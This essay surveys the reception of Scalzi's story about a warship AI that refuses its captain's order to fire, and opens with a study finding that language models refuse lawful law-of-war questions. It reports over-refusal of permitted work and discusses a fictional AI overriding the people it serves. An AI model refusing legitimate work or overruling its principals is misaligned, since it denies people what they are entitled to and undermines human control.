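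Neither result looks much like conscience. Johns and colleagues read through the refusals and found that words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to trigger them, even in questions about when soldiers may lawfully use their weapons. One model, Qwen 3 Next 80B, refused questions about the law of neutrality, apparently because they touched on borders and sovereignty. It would be strange to object to such questions on moral grounds. Trained caution explains these cases better, although the researchers inferred the triggers from the answers and did not test them by rewording the questions.

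Being trained to refuse doesn't rule out moral judgement, since people learn their scruples too. But these refusals don't depend on anything morally important. Johns and colleagues asked only about lawful conduct, so they could detect unwarranted refusals but couldn't tell whether a model refuses when it should. A better test would give a model lawful and unlawful versions of the same request, such as planning a strike on an ammunition depot and on a working hospital, and check whether it helps with the first and refuses the second.

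## How critics and readers received it

Most critics reviewed the story as one of nineteen in *The New Space Opera 2* or one of 34 in *Twenty-First Century Science Fiction*, and gave it two or three sentences. Few asked whether the Wicked was right to disobey. Critics disagreed mainly about the story's use of Asimov's Three Laws. Some were delighted to see them again, and others thought science fiction should have moved on by 2009.

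### The 2009 anthology

Charles Tan, reviewing the anthology on his blog in August 2009, praised the story as "very Asimov in more ways than one". He compared it to *I, Robot* because a computer behaves mysteriously and part of the thrill is working out why. He also liked the upbeat language and thought the story was no longer than it needed to be.

Experienced science fiction readers may solve the mystery early, because the computer is the obvious suspect when a warship's weapons stop working. Hooper, in her undated review for Fantasy Literature, called the self-aware computer an old cliché and the story "a little obvious, but entertaining nonetheless".

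Waters enjoyed it more than either of them. In his undated review for Tangent Online, he imagined Arthur C. Clarke dancing in his grave and described the ship as "HAL a hundred times over". HAL is the computer in Clarke's *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills most of its crew, so the comparison fits the locked controls much better than the ship's motive.

Ian Sales wrote the harshest of the early reviews, in the January–February 2010 issue of the British magazine *Interzone*. He granted that the story has spaceships, AIs and a war with aliens, but found in it "neither the vigour, scale, nor inventiveness of new space opera". Part of his complaint was about the book's "new space opera" label, since he thought several of the stories belonged to older kinds of science fiction. A story about two ships and one decision is bound to be small in scale, which need not be a fault, but the charge about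 inventiveness is harder to answer because the central idea dates from 1942. Sales did not include Scalzi among the seven contributors whose stories, in his view, showed what had been good in recent science fiction.

Richard Larson made a related point in Strange Horizons, an online magazine of speculative fiction. He thought the anthology leaned towards the traditional end of the genre. His examples included Scalzi's nod to Asimov's Laws and Mike Resnick's story, which borrows from Walter M. Miller's novel *A Canticle for Leibowitz*. He was hard on Resnick's story but didn't say whether he liked Scalzi's. Tan had taken nearly the opposite view of the book, writing that its contents "aren't your grandfather's space opera".

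### The 2013 reprint

When the story reappeared in *Twenty-First Century Science Fiction*, Fantasy Literature reviewed it again, this time unfavorably. The reviewer admired 32 of the 34 stories and named Scalzi's first of the two that failed. The reviewer complained that the characters, despite some having women's or non-Western names, all sound like Scalzi on his blog, and that he doesn't describe them or their surroundings. The reviewer called them "multiple copies of the same cardboard cutout" and considered interstellar war against aliens a device that was already tired before Scalzi was born.

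This reviewer had read only one novel and one novella by Scalzi besides this story, and disliked the characters in all three, but other readers had similar complaints. Jamie, on Goodreads in 2019, found the concept interesting and the characters flat, and Tim thought the story was too short to develop anybody. Lesa disagreed, though she singled out only the ship's growth.

The objection matters more here than it would in a plain adventure story, because this story centers on a debate about whether a machine may overrule its captain. That debate needs a captain who thinks for himself, and if Obwije sounds like everyone else on the bridge, the ship wins the argument too easily.

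LibraryThing, a site where readers catalogue and review their books, has three reviews of the same anthology. One reader, who read the book ten years late, complained that Scalzi's story "requires all of its main characters to be idiots" but didn't explain why. This may be a ruder version of Hooper's objection, since a crew that takes a long time to suspect its own computer will look slow to anyone who has already guessed. The same reader conceded that the editors were right to include the story, because it is typical of a popular writer and such writers are a key part of the century's science fiction, though the reader wished they weren't.

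The other two liked it. One placed it among the four best stories in the book and enjoyed the way "tropes of first contact and intelligent spaceships collide". The other, Eamonn Murphy, whose review first appeared on the website SFCrowsnest, had never read Scalzi before. He found the story clever, amusing and thought-provoking, and planned to look for more of Scalzi's work.

*The Future Is a Foreign Country* (2013), a dismissive review in the Los Angeles Review of Books, suggested that the editors had included some stories to placate readers "who like their fiction pre-chewed". It described Scalzi's as the *Star Trek* of the 1960s crossed with Robert Sheckley, who wrote short satirical science fiction in the 1950s. The reviewer conceded that these weren't bad models and that the stories of this type were all competent. In 2015 a Goodreads reader called Steve also compared the story to *Star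 Trek*, but as praise, saying he could see it as an episode.

Gardner Dozois, co-editor of the 2009 anthology, reviewed the reprint volume for Publishers Weekly in September 2013. He counted Scalzi among the new writers who had become big names. But his three favourite stories included only one from his own anthology, Peter Watts's "The Island".

### Whether it is funny

Reviewers disagreed about how funny the story is. Waters called it one of the funniest in the 2009 book, Tan noticed some humour, and Steve found it "often humorous". But Matt, on Goodreads in February 2012, thought it strange to read Scalzi without his usual humour. Kate, writing the day before, called it more serious than his other work, and in 2023 Henri Ette also missed his usual humour.

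Waters said that the story was not written in a particularly humorous style, which probably explains why readers disagreed about whether it was funny. His remark suggests that the comedy lies in the situation. A captain who has chased his enemy for days gives the order to fire, and his warship refuses on ethical grounds. The story tells this seriously, so it is funny to readers who picture the scene on the bridge, but those who expect Scalzi's usual jokes will find few.

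The answer affects how seriously to take the ship. If the story is a joke about a computer that has read too much Asimov, the gaps in the ship's reasoning are part of the joke, and complaining about them would be heavy-handed. Murphy, at least, found the story both amusing and thought-provoking.

### Ratings and awards

Ordinary readers have been kinder than the critics. By early February 2026 the story had 1,527 ratings on Goodreads.

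| Stars | Ratings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 457 | 30% |
| Four | 667 | 44% |
| Three | 338 | 22% |
| Two | 39 | 3% |
| One | 26 | 2% |

About 74% of the ratings are four or five stars, and the average is just under four. Four stars is the most common rating, and the comments suggest this is because many readers enjoyed the story but wished it were longer. Baffi gave it four and a half stars in 2017, withholding the last half star only because it ended so soon.

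These figures reflect the opinions of Scalzi's fans more than those of readers in general. People who seek out a short ebook by a particular author usually like him already, and several of the comments praise Scalzi at greater length than the story. Wil Wheaton, for example, gave the story five out of five and wanted to adapt it into a screenplay if Scalzi hadn't already made a deal. He was hardly a neutral judge, since he has narrated several of Scalzi's audiobooks. He was also in the mood for the story because he had just finished one of Asimov's robot stories when his Kindle recommended it.

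The story seems to have won no awards. The Science Fiction Awards Database's *John Scalzi Chronology*, updated in April 2026, lists two of the anthologies that contain it but no award or nomination for the story. According to the same database, the *Locus* readers whose poll gave the 2009 anthology its award also ranked five of its stories in the fiction categories, the lowest at 33rd among the novelettes, but Scalzi's was not one of them.

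The Hugo Awards for the same year give a finer measure, because the organisers published the nominations that fell short as well as the finalists. Members of the World Science Fiction Convention nominate and vote for the Hugos, and Aussiecon 4's *2010 Hugo Awards Voting and Nominations* (2010) lists every novelette with at least twelve nominations. Four are from *The New Space Opera 2*, including "The Island", which won. Scalzi's story is not on that list or on the short story list, which required at least ten nominations.

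Voters knew Scalzi's work well but preferred his novella *The God Engines*. It received 79 nominations that year, more than any other novella, and finished second in the final vote.

### A parable about AI

A few readers have taken the story as a parable about artificial intelligence, but they disagree on the moral. Some find it hopeful. Pilla, on Goodreads in December 2019, compared it to stories in which AIs decide to wipe out mankind, "only opposite". Another reader, writing about an AI's conscience in 2020, thought it might redeem the flaws of our species. Gary Bunker, reviewing the anthology *Resist* on Goodreads, praised "the tale of an ethical spaceship".

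Others read the story as a warning. In October 2020, Dr. T Loves Books applied its moral about unintended results to the people developing AI. In August 2025, Daniel Erickson called the story's question chilling and said it was "lurking in your phone", though he ended by telling everyone to rejoice.

The plot supports both a reassuring and a worrying reading, because the ship developed its conscience by accident. The accident turned out well, but an engineer ought to worry that the next ship to become self-aware might adopt a worse moral code.

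In a third reading, the Laws are a faith. A German reader called Dogfood, reviewing *Resist* in February 2019, thought the story left readers wondering whether an AI can develop a religion, and when a group's pursuit of common goals becomes one. Kirkus Reviews had hinted at something similar in 2013, when its review of the reprint anthology described "intelligent warships that become infected with Asimovism". Larson missed this, although most of his review was about how the other stories treat faith.

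Ed Erwin, another reader of *Resist*, asks what would happen if AIs developed "a 4th law of robotics that makes them even more moral than humans", which makes it less likely that Hooper was writing loosely about an extra law. Erwin doesn't say what the law requires either, but other comments may help. Kirkus describes more than one warship adopting the idea, and the LibraryThing reader who mentioned first contact can hardly have meant the humans and the Tarin, who are already at war. Perhaps the two ships' minds meet and one converts the other. That would fit a law about passing the Laws on, and Dogfood's religion even better.

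Most people who comment on the story don't discuss it as a parable about real machines. Of the two dozen or so comments that Goodreads displays first, ten mention Asimov and only two connect the story to the technology people are building now. No professional reviewer treated it as a comment on real machines. In a 2012 review, Laurel wrote only that Asimov would have been pleased.

This silence is weaker evidence than it looks, because reviewers were trying not to spoil the ending, and they couldn't say much about the meaning of the ship's actions without revealing what it does and why. Murphy said that describing the plot would spoil it, and Wheaton thought even the publisher's blurb gave away too much. That blurb, on Subterranean Press's page, doesn't mention artificial intelligence.

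The anthology reviews date from years when a machine that argued with its owner was still plainly fiction. Nearly all the comments that draw lessons about AI come from 2019 or later, and the one about phones is from 2025. Later readers may be reading the parable into the story, but there are too few comments to establish a trend.

The editors who reprinted the story offer little support for any particular reading. Hartwell and Nielsen Hayden were choosing new writers, and Scalzi would have qualified whatever his story was about. Gary Whitta told Gizmodo Australia that he meant *Resist* as a response to current politics, but didn't explain why he wanted a story from 2009. The book's Goodreads description includes the phrase "possible tomorrows we hope to avoid", which is an odd fit for a future where the warships make peace, unless it refers to the war. The reason for including the story may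 have been practical. Whitta said that nobody involved would take any money and that the proceeds would go to the American Civil Liberties Union, and a busy author can contribute a reprint with little work.

None of these reviewers quotes Scalzi on what he meant by the story or connects it with research on AI safety. Book reviews can't show whether researchers in that field have read it.

The reception of *Resist* suggests that the story doesn't preach. A reader called Jim went through all 27 pieces in January 2019 and said that ten of them "sucked", mostly because they put their message ahead of entertainment. He rated only six very good, including "The Tale of the Wicked", because he thought it was a great take on Asimov's robotics.
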